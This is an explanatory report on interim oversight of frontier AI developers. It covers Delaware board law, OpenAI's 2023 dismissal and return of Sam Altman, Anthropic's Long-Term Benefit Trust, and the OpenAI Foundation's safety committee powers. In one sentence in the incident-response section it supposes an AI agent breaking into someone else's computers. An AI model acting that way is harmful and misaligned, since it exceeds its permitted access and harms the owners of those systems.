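# Interim oversight of frontier AI developers when their leadership is removed or their regulator is captured

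## Who oversees a frontier AI developer, and how that can fail

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like any large company, a developer answers to its board of directors, its owners, the courts and public regulators. Interim oversight is a temporary arrangement for when some of these no longer work. It gives a person or public body, called an interim authority, the power to supervise or manage the company until ordinary oversight resumes.

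Most of the legal tools for interim oversight are older than the AI industry. Judges use them on deadlocked companies, financial regulators on failing lenders, and prosecutors on companies that have settled criminal cases. It is unclear how well they would work on a company whose main asset is the weights of an AI model.

### The ordinary chain of control

Anthropic, like most large US companies, is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law supplies the default rules. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a company's business under the direction of its board. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without a reason. The board hires and fires the chief executive, who runs the company and hires everyone else. Stockholders therefore control the company indirectly, by replacing directors, and cannot themselves order a model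 off the market. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so either its members elect the directors or the sitting directors choose their successors.

Between elections, directors are under a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the people or purpose they serve. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's public guide to its corporate law, explains both parts of this duty. Loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests ahead of the company's. Loyalty also requires a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. Courts are lenient about care because, under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. A board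 that read the safety evidence, thought about it and released a dangerous model anyway would probably have met its duty of care.

Courts and regulators are outside this chain. A court rules only on disputes brought by someone with the right to sue. A regulator can inspect a company and give it orders without waiting for a lawsuit, but only within the powers a legislature has granted it.

Decisions about particular models fall near the bottom of the chain. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's internal rules, a staff group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a designated stand-in decides whether the model is safe enough to release. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker of having seen no explicit mandate to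 defer to the board on such a decision. A dispute over who is chief executive can therefore also affect who decides which models are released to the public.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have added

Under the default chain, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic observed when it explained its own structure in 2023, so directors lean towards stockholders' financial interests. But the harm from a dangerous model would fall largely on people who own no shares. Both companies have changed the chain with this in mind.

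Each is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, however, directors owe no duty to the people the company is meant to benefit. A decision satisfies the duty to balance if it is informed, disinterested and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that PBC status was not enough by itself, because it permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone for doing so.

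Both companies therefore also use a special share, which carries a governing power, such as electing directors, with little or no economic value. Delaware law lets a company's charter give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and from then on only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock market listing that November, describes two such shares. Class T elects a majority of the board, four directors out of seven. Class F belongs to a company whose only initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, and carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. OpenAI's special share is its Class N. With it the nonprofit above the company would keep control of the board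 even after selling its entire 26 per cent stake, as Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out. (Anthropic has a Class N as well, but that is non-voting stock, mostly in the hands of business partners.)

How well a special share works depends on who holds it. OpenAI's is held by a nonprofit parent, a charity that controls a for-profit company and owes its loyalty to a charitable purpose instead of to investors. This parent, the OpenAI Foundation, describes itself as a separate nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC. It can appoint and remove all of that company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a model.

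Anthropic's Class T shares belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design, describes it as a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take a careless trustee to court, but a purpose trust may have no beneficiaries. Delaware law therefore provides for an "enforcer", whom the trust document names or, failing that, a court appoints. Since August 2025, the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* has expressly allowed the trust document to give the enforcer, or some other person, the sole right to enforce the trust's terms.

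### Two failures, and both at once

A leadership crisis is a period in which a company's top leaders have been removed, have left, or disagree about who is in charge. OpenAI went through one in November 2023, when its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned four days later.

Suppose a developer's seven directors vote four to three on a Friday to dismiss the chief executive, and name no successor. On Sunday one of the four resigns under pressure from investors. The remaining six are evenly split on whether to reverse the dismissal, so no motion passes. A new model is due for release on Wednesday. The head of research wants to delay it, the head of product wants to go ahead, and each has the support of three directors. Meanwhile, the servers run and the staff come to work. The company's contracts still bind it, because under Delaware law a failure to elect officers does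 not affect the corporation itself.

In a young company, the same few people may be founders, directors and managers. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* traces part of OpenAI's trouble to this overlap. When founders in these roles quarrel, the dispute involves both the board and management, leaving nobody above them to settle it.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, steadily shifts regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Suppose a public agency must review the safety tests of every frontier model. Over several years, it hires most of its technical staff from one developer, adopts test standards that the developer's lawyers drafted, and loses two directors in a row to well-paid jobs there. Then a test shows that one of the developer's new models gives real help to someone planning an attack. The agency accepts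 the developer's own retest and closes the file. Nobody took a bribe, and each step had a respectable reason. An agency that is merely short of money or has a weak statute may reach the same result without being captured, but it needs a different remedy.

If only one of the two fails, the other can still act. A sound regulator can demand information and block a dangerous release while the board is in turmoil, and a sound board can refuse such a release even if the regulator is captured. If both fail at the same time, neither can make up for the other, and the captured agency may make matters worse. In the first hypothetical, it could announce that it will deal only with the dismissed chief executive, which would decide the dispute in favour of the side it already serves. It could also offer to supply the interim manager. A court could still intervene, but someone has to apply to it, and those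 entitled to do so are mostly stockholders, who may have taken sides themselves.

### What is at stake in the gap

A developer's model weights, the numbers from training that make up the finished model, are its most portable asset, and anyone who copies them has the model. In a dispute, whoever holds the passwords and keys to the servers controls the weights in practice, even if the board has formally given authority to someone else. A departing faction could take a copy, and an outside thief could take advantage of the confusion to steal one.

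Large training runs raise a different problem because they continue until someone stops them. Stopping a run may waste a great deal of money, but letting it continue may produce a more capable model when no one has clear authority over its testing. After a release, a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own machines, but it cannot undo harm the model has already done or recall weights it has published.

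Incident response allows the least time to act. If criminals are misusing a model, or an AI agent has broken into someone else's computers, a person with recognised authority must shut off access, preserve the evidence and warn those affected, perhaps within hours. That work depends on staff, who can leave. INSEAD Knowledge noted that Microsoft offered in 2023 to take on OpenAI's highly paid experts as a group. An interim authority that takes over after the security and safety teams have left has legal power over systems it may not be able to operate.

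### Who can step in, and to do what

Four kinds of outsider recur in the law, including custodians and receivers. A court appoints a custodian to run a company during a deadlock or similar trouble. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter lets a stockholder apply for one when, for example, the directors are too divided to act, the stockholders cannot end the division, and the business faces irreparable injury. The custodian normally continues the business rather than winding it up. A receiver has the same powers over an insolvent company. The Delaware Code's *Insolvency; Receivers and Trustees* subchapter lets a creditor or stockholder apply for a receiver, who takes charge of the company's assets and affairs for as long as the court thinks necessary.

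A conservator is a public body that takes over a company's management under a statute to preserve the company. The model case is the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which became conservator of the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. FHFA's *Questions and Answers on Conservatorship* (2008) says that the conservator takes on all the powers of the directors, officers and shareholders. A monitor, an outsider placed in a company under a settlement or court order, has far less power and only checks and reports on compliance. The Department of Justice's *monitor selection policy* treats monitors as a resource for assessing whether a company is complying with a criminal settlement or plea agreement.

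An interim authority may manage the company, veto particular acts, or only observe and report. Its title is a poor guide to which of these it does. FHFA has ultimate authority over everything Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do, but both companies still have boards and managers, who must consult FHFA and get its approval when it tells them to. Much of this is closer to a veto than to management, though FHFA can still use its wider authority.

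Managing the company gives an authority the most power, but it is also the hardest role because the authority must keep research, security and payroll running at once. Holding a veto is less demanding. The SSC can halt a release without running the company, even when a model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. But the holder of a veto can block only the acts it hears about in time, and a veto alone doesn't let it close a security hole or name an acting chief executive. An observer is the easiest kind of overseer for a company to accept, but also the easiest to ignore. A monitor's report changes nothing unless someone with power acts on it, which may not happen if the report goes to a captured regulator.

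The OpenAI Foundation and the LTBT have the right to elect directors, which lets them choose who does the managing but is not itself one of these jobs. The right therefore takes effect only once new directors are seated and agree on what to do.

### Eight questions for any arrangement

Anyone who has to set up interim oversight, or to judge an arrangement that already exists, can put the same eight questions to it.

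1. What is its legal basis? A statute, a court order, a company charter and a contract bind different people, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise in the very week it matters.
2. What triggers it, and who can pull the trigger? Some powers wait for insolvency or a formal deadlock, and a developer can be in serious trouble without either.
3. How fast can it act? The useful measure is the time from the triggering event to the first binding instruction, including nights and weekends.
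4. What can it see? Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company is governed, because it need not publish much. An interim authority needs a right to documents, test results, systems and staff, and some way to notice when one of them is missing.
5. Is it competent? Someone has to read a safety evaluation, secure the weights and judge whether to interrupt a training run. INSEAD Knowledge doubted that any group of six people could have all the experience needed to decide how fast AI should advance. Keeping one company safe for a month is a smaller task, though still a specialised one.
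6. Can it stop an act? The legal power to forbid a release is worth little if the engineers who would carry out the order do not recognise the person giving it.
7. Of whom is it independent? The developer is the obvious answer, but an authority may also depend on one faction of the board, on a large investor, or on the government of the day. Money, shared board seats and hopes of a later job can all create the tie.
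8. How does it end? There should be a date or an event that closes it, a named person or court to decide that the event has happened, and a working board or regulator to take the power back. Without these, a temporary manager may stay for years, or leave early and hand the company to whoever caused the trouble.

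## The first days after a chief executive is removed

Within hours of dismissing a chief executive, a board must confirm that the vote was valid, name an interim chief executive, decide who may approve model releases and large training runs, preserve the records, and tell staff, investors, cloud suppliers and regulators who is in charge. Delaware law covers the validity of the vote in some detail and leaves the other tasks largely to the company. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but five days later he was back and three of the four were leaving the board.

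### Five days at OpenAI

The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had a board of six. Altman was the company's chief executive, Greg Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders. Much of what the public now knows about the board's decision to remove Altman comes from the 2026 trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk lost because the jury found that he had waited too long to sue (Fortune, 2026).

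Sutskever set the dismissal in motion. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, record Toner's testimony that Sutskever came forward with serious concerns about Altman. Toner said a "pattern of behavior" related to honesty, rather than any single act, led to the dismissal. Sutskever made his case to the three outside directors in a 52-page memo that drew heavily on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

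*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI announced the decision on Friday in a blog post that gave one reason, that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. The board removed Brockman, who had not been at the meeting, as chair but wanted to keep him as president. He resigned the same day.

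Investors and employees began pressing for Altman's return at once. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) cites reports that by Saturday the board itself wanted both men back. Murati, two days into the job, was trying to rehire them. On Sunday the board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, and said it stood by its decision to remove Altman. Early on Monday, Altman texted Murati to ask how things were going, and she replied that they were "directionally very bad."

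Later on Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory within the company. By Fan and Nguyen's figures, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. The number of signatures later passed 750.

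*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Another option was a merger with Anthropic, which at first showed "excitement" at the idea, according to Sutskever's testimony in Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, but no merger followed. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member who stayed on from the old board. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat at that stage.

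The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

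The trial evidence fits the finding about haste. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that the process was rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience. The finding about safety is harder to accept as it stands. According to Field, the directors' complaints included allegations that Altman had misled them about safety processes. The directors may not have had a particular dangerous product in mind, but a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what it is told about safety tests.

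### Checking the vote and filling the board

Under the Delaware Code, a majority of all directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can act, unless the company's own rules require more. On a seven-member board, three directors can therefore dismiss a chief executive at a meeting that only four attend. The board can act without a meeting only if every director signs a written consent, so a chief executive with a board seat can block this by refusing.

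A company's bylaws add their own rules about notice and removal. The OpenAI nonprofit's bylaws of January 2016, filed with California's attorney general alongside its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), let any two directors call a special meeting with 48 hours' notice to every director by phone or email. They also made the directors the nonprofit's only members, and a majority of the members could remove a director without notice by signing a document. If these rules still applied in 2023, four of the six directors could first have removed Altman and Brockman from the board and then, as the whole remaining board, dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. The document of 16 November, which has four signatures, is at least consistent with that route.

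OpenAI's bylaws appear to have conflicted with its original certificate of incorporation, which states that the corporation has no members. In Delaware, bylaws may not contradict the certificate. OpenAI may have amended either document before 2023, and the point never reached a court, which would have had to decide who validly held office. A board should still check for this kind of conflict in advance, because a lawyer for the losing side would look for it.

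Dismissing a chief executive does not automatically remove that person from the board. In a company with ordinary stockholders, the directors cannot remove a fellow director, so the dismissed executive may keep attending meetings and vote on a successor. OpenAI's directors avoided this problem only because they were also its members.

The opposite danger is that too few directors remain. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of the remaining directors can normally fill a vacancy, even if they are too few for a quorum. A sole remaining director can also do so. If a class of shares elects certain directors, the remaining directors elected by that class fill its vacancies. If no directors remain, any officer or stockholder can call a stockholders' meeting or ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order an election.

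Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, only members could elect directors, and a director who left the board also stopped being a member. If the whole board had resigned at once, nobody would have had the right to choose successors. Directors can avoid such a gap by setting a future date for their resignations to take effect, because Delaware law normally lets them vote on their replacements before they leave.

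Emergency bylaws probably would not solve these problems. The Delaware Code lets a board adopt special rules for an attack on the United States, a nuclear disaster, a catastrophe such as a pandemic, or a "similar emergency condition". During the emergency, these rules can let any officer or director call a meeting, let whoever attends form a quorum, and let officers on a list the board approved beforehand sit as directors. The board can also set a line of succession in case officers become unable to do their work. About a fifth of US-incorporated companies in the S&P 500 had such bylaws by August 2021, according to the law firm Skadden (2021). A dispute over who should be chief executive is not much like the emergencies the Code lists, so a developer that wants a line of succession for such a dispute should put it in its ordinary bylaws.

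### Choosing the interim chief executive

Delaware law requires only that a company have enough officers to sign formal documents and one to keep the minutes. The board fills a vacant office unless the bylaws provide another method. The statute sets no deadline for naming an interim chief executive and does not limit what that person may do, so the board has to write any limits into the resolution that makes the appointment.

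OpenAI's directors made Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would publicly support their decision. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet Toner testified that Murati told the board she did not want to serve unless it could "legitimize" its decision. Toner argued that Murati's own account of events would have made it legitimate. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati, however, described her concerns as "completely management related" and said she had wanted Altman to lead with more clarity.

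The appointment also gave Murati a chief executive's usual power to hire. In the texts that Field describes, Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew that Murati had rehired him, and she said yes. The interim chief executive had thus used her office to reverse the dismissal that led to her appointment. The board could have withheld this authority by adding a sentence to the resolution stating that only the board could make agreements with the dismissed person.

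An outsider such as Shear has fewer loyalties but also knows less, and Shear took the post without having seen the evidence. Whether a board prefers an insider or an outsider, it should give the candidate its reasons before the vote and get a written acceptance, although this adds one more person who could leak the plan.

### Releases, records and messages

An interim chief executive inherits the power to approve releases only if the company's rules attach it to the office. At OpenAI today, the chief executive or a designated stand-in makes that decision, so a dismissed chief executive may leave behind a stand-in they chose. Delaware law lets the board set officers' duties by resolution and give a committee nearly all of the board's powers. The board could therefore set up a committee of two directors on the day of the vote, cancel earlier delegations, and require both directors' signatures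 for any release or new large training run. It would also have to name the engineers who take orders from the committee and tell them directly.

A board that has never been involved in releases will find this difficult. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Such directors would first have to ask staff which releases and training runs were pending. Staff who side with the dismissed chief executive may be slow to answer.

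The Delaware Code requires an officer to record the board's proceedings and the company to file written consents with its minutes. These rules preserve a record of the formal decision, but the evidence behind it is usually in emails, chat messages and personal phones. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also testified that he had not checked several of its claims with the people involved, and that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. Before the announcement, the board should have its lawyers copy the evidence and order staff to stop deleting messages. Security staff should also preserve the logs showing who has opened or copied model weights.

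The last job is to tell people about the removal. A listed company has four business days to report a chief executive's departure to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI was private in 2023, so it could choose whom to tell and when. Staff need to know whose instructions to follow. A cloud supplier needs the name of someone who can authorise changes to the company's account, because two people may otherwise give it conflicting orders. Microsoft was both OpenAI's main investor and its supplier of computing power. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get clear answers from OpenAI's directors about their reasons for the removal. Courthouse News quotes him as saying it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned".

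### Why legal power was not enough

The four directors never lost a vote. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four remaining seats and could have kept refusing. They gave way because the company's staff were about to leave. People who have studied the crisis disagree about why the staff were prepared to go.

Poor preparation is the simplest explanation. The board had no settled interim leader and no account of its reasons that it was willing to publish, and according to WilmerHale it gave important stakeholders no warning. A separate Fortune (2023) article called the board fairly small and inexperienced. Yet some of the secrecy was deliberate. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. A board that consults its main investor and senior staff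 beforehand may never reach a vote. It can still prepare in secret by drafting a fuller statement and choosing an interim leader who will defend it. OpenAI's directors did neither, and within a day there were reports that they wanted Altman back.

Employees had a financial reason to want him back. OpenAI was arranging a sale in which they could turn shares into cash, at a reported valuation of about $86 billion (press reports cited in Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024), and a long crisis could have ended the sale. It is hard to establish how much this influenced them. Sutskever held $4 billion in vested shares at the time, according to TechYes (2026), and still voted for the dismissal. He later testified that he had not worried about losing them. Another employee who signed the letter, a safety researcher named Campbell, told the jury that she did so because she feared OpenAI's staff would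 otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (Sarkari Forms). Neither witness had much reason to admit to greed, and two people are a poor sample of 700, but their testimony makes it unsafe to assume that employees signed the letter to protect the share sale.

Microsoft's offer let OpenAI's staff credibly threaten to move together, under the same boss, to a company that already supplied their computing power. Otherwise, several hundred people would have had to resign and look for work separately. Nadella said that he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but the order of events suggests that its offer mattered a great deal. On Sunday night the board was firm enough to hire Shear, and Murati told Altman that sending the staff letter "wouldn't matter". The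 offer became public on Monday, and by Tuesday night the board had agreed to go.

Under OpenAI's nonprofit structure, the directors answered to no shareholders, so they had no owners to consult or back them up. Jason Schloetzer, a business scholar at Georgetown University, told Fortune that nonprofit control had made sense given OpenAI's strategy, but that the pressure to make money from the technology was perhaps too great. Fan and Nguyen blame the tension between OpenAI's mission and its business, and propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a committee could have asked better questions about safety before November 2023, but it would not have kept the staff from leaving.

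The structure does explain one weakness, which is that a mission to benefit humanity, unlike a duty to stockholders, can make the ruin of the company look acceptable. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that allowing that could be consistent with the mission. He thought at the time that this was plainly wrong. The directors had dismissed the chief executive before agreeing on how much of the company they were willing to lose, and their opponents had strong reason to test how much they would accept.

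The strongest of these explanations are poor preparation and Microsoft's offer. The directors lost their allies in the first two days because they had prepared poorly, and the offer then gave those former allies somewhere to go. OpenAI has since made its chief executive harder to remove. Citing trial documents, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that the October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors for dismissal. This rule might not have saved Altman in 2023, because all three of the nonprofit's outside directors approved his removal.

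### Nvidia and the president

Control of a company can change several times in the first days after its chief executive is removed. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Two days later it chose Emmett Shear to replace her. Most of the company's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Within five days of his removal, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for him to return under a new board.

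On Sunday 22 November President Trump posted that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang. The board did so the next day by a unanimous vote, after what it described as input from senior US officials (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC in an interview quoted in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). He declined to say whether he had called into the board meeting, but said he was in effect "represented at the board".

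Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) relays a New York Times account in which Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to work with the board. Vance spoke privately with Huang over the weekend and worked to secure two assurances the directors needed: that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security, and that he was not facing criminal charges.

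Both facts bore directly on whether Huang could do the job, and only the government could supply them. They might have been enough to change a careful board's mind, and stockholders seem to have liked the result. Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026) reports that the shares rose 33 per cent at the opening bell. But the president had publicly named the outcome he wanted before the board voted, the SEC was investigating Nvidia's disclosures, and the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation connected with the suspected diversion of the company's chips. The directors could not easily treat an assurance from that government as neutral advice. They also reinstated Huang while a committee of independent directors was still examining whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him.

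Kress's appointment did not set off a revolt like the one at OpenAI, and no rival company offered to hire Nvidia's staff. Better preparation by the board would not have removed the pressure from Washington. At both companies, however, the outsiders got the outcome they wanted because the directors voted for it, which left nothing obviously unlawful for a court to undo. The pressure on Nvidia was unusually visible because Trump boasted about it in public, and a private phone call might never have become known.

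Directors at a frontier developer could get the same kind of call from an official who controls its export licences or government contracts. They can reply that they will consider any facts the government puts in writing, signed by an official with authority to vouch for them, and will vote after their own investigators have reported. They should also record the call in the minutes, so that an outsider who later reviews the decision knows who asked for it.

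## Nonprofit control: what the OpenAI Foundation can do

The OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 governed a nonprofit that controlled the business directly. Since October 2025 that nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has supervised a separate company, OpenAI Group PBC, through its power over the company's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The Foundation can no longer dismiss the chief executive directly, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

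### The agreements of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control. The for-profit company would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have funded work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce charity law in their states, could object because the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates and holds assets in California.

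Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, spent a year reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after "prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, with most of the same commitments. The memorandum works like a contract, in that neither side can end it without the other's written consent and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Attorney General Bonta's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete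 information. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety.

### Who can change the company's board

The Foundation's control comes from its special share, the Class N stock. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds this stock. It can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give the stock up.

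Other shareholders can also remove directors, under Article V of the company's certificate of incorporation, by a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a commentary by campaigners who had opposed the restructuring. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine.

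Other shareholders would find it hard to win a vote to remove directors. If votes match economic stakes, the Foundation has 26 per cent and the others have 74 per cent, and holders of about nine-tenths of those other shares would have to favour removal. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements. A director who had delayed a valuable model might still take the threat seriously, and Not For Private Gain argues that giving shareholders any such power weakens the nonprofit's control.

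The Foundation's power over the board matters most in a dispute about the chief executive. Altman is the only employee on the company's board. Under the two-thirds rule that Shopifreaks reported, if the board has nine members, six of the other eight must vote to dismiss him, and three can block the dismissal.

Unless the Foundation's own rules require more than a majority, six of its eleven directors could remove those three from the company's board and appoint others. If the two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board both wanted the chief executive gone, they would need only four of the directors who sit on both boards to join them, compared with the six votes needed at the company. Nobody has tried replacing directors this way, and it would probably cause a bigger crisis than the one it was meant to settle. Even so, the two-thirds rule protects a chief executive only while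 a majority of the Foundation's board tolerates the result.

### Consent, notice and meetings

Paragraph 7 of the memorandum requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before it changes its governance guidelines, rewrites its public benefit purpose, agrees to a liquidation event or a sale of material assets, or issues more Class N stock. The company also needs this approval to create most kinds of new stock with a vote on directors, or to change its charter or bylaws in a way that does particular harm to the Class N holder.

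The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the most serious changes: a change of control, a change of mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

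Outside these transactions, the attorneys general rely mainly on meetings. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to California's attorney general twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter or "more frequently as needed".

Removing a chief executive, releasing a model and starting a training run are on neither the list of acts that need consent nor the list of acts that need notice. An attorney general might therefore learn of a leadership crisis from the news, and could not charge the Foundation for experts unless the crisis also led to one of the listed transactions.

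### How the Foundation controls safety decisions

Directors of a PBC usually have to balance several interests, but on safety and security, paragraph 8 requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director deciding whether to delay a release for more safety tests may not count the lost revenue as a reason against the delay.

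The rule covers directors and SSC members but does not mention the managers who make most safety decisions before a board hears of them. Its scope is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". A release decision plainly falls within that phrase, but a decision to spend less on monitoring or to accept a military contract might not.

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, and its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive whatever the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about safety. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models". Under paragraph 9, a contract between the Foundation and the company gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over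 the company's actions on safety and security.

That contract may cover more than releases. The committee's remit includes model development as well as deployment, so its approval right might allow it to stop a training run or a dangerous internal test. But neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public. An SSC member who expects to use these powers in an emergency should have the exact wording on hand, along with a lawyer's opinion on whether it covers models still in training.

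### Ten days to a release

Suppose six of OpenAI Group's directors dismiss the chief executive on a Monday. A new model is due for release on Thursday of the following week. The directors name an interim chief executive, who wants to keep the release date because a delay would alarm customers and investors.

Paragraph 10 entitled Kolter to attend the meeting, so the SSC can start work the same day. It asks for the model's test results, but some of the staff who ran the tests support the dismissed chief executive and don't reply. Paragraph 13 requires the company to lend the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board settle any disagreement over what those are. But a decision from the full board could take two or three of the ten days.

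On Wednesday the SSC concludes that the tests are incomplete and orders a delay under paragraph 11. It can do this without the interim chief executive's agreement or proof that the model has crossed one of OpenAI's risk thresholds. If the company prepares to release the model anyway, the Foundation can remove directors under paragraph 2 or sue to enforce its contract. California's attorney general can ask the court in San Francisco to enforce the memorandum. The threat of removal would probably work fastest, since removal needs only a vote.

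The committee would have less power over other urgent matters. It cannot appoint an interim chief executive, and the memorandum does not mention custody of the model weights. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has a central system for halting running models, but the memorandum does not give the SSC control of it.

Suppose investors offer a settlement on Friday under which the dismissed chief executive would return and investors would get shares that let them elect some of the directors. The Foundation would have to approve the deal in writing and, because the deal would reduce the Class N rights, give the attorney general 21 days' notice. The release date would pass before the deal could take effect. A deal that changed only the chief executive and the board, like the one that brought Altman back in 2023, would not require notice.

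All of this assumes that the Foundation's board can reach a decision. Nine people sit on both boards, so if they are divided over the chief executive, the Foundation's board will be similarly divided. It also cannot independently review a vote that its own members have already cast. The SSC has the same problem. Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only Foundation directors who are not on the company's board, so any other member of the committee has probably just voted on the dismissal. Some may support a halt because they distrust the interim chief executive, and others may oppose it to show that the company is stable.

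Kolter and Christiano, the two outsiders, could decide the outcome at the Foundation if the nine dual directors split five to four. If seven of the nine agreed, the outsiders could object but not change the outcome.

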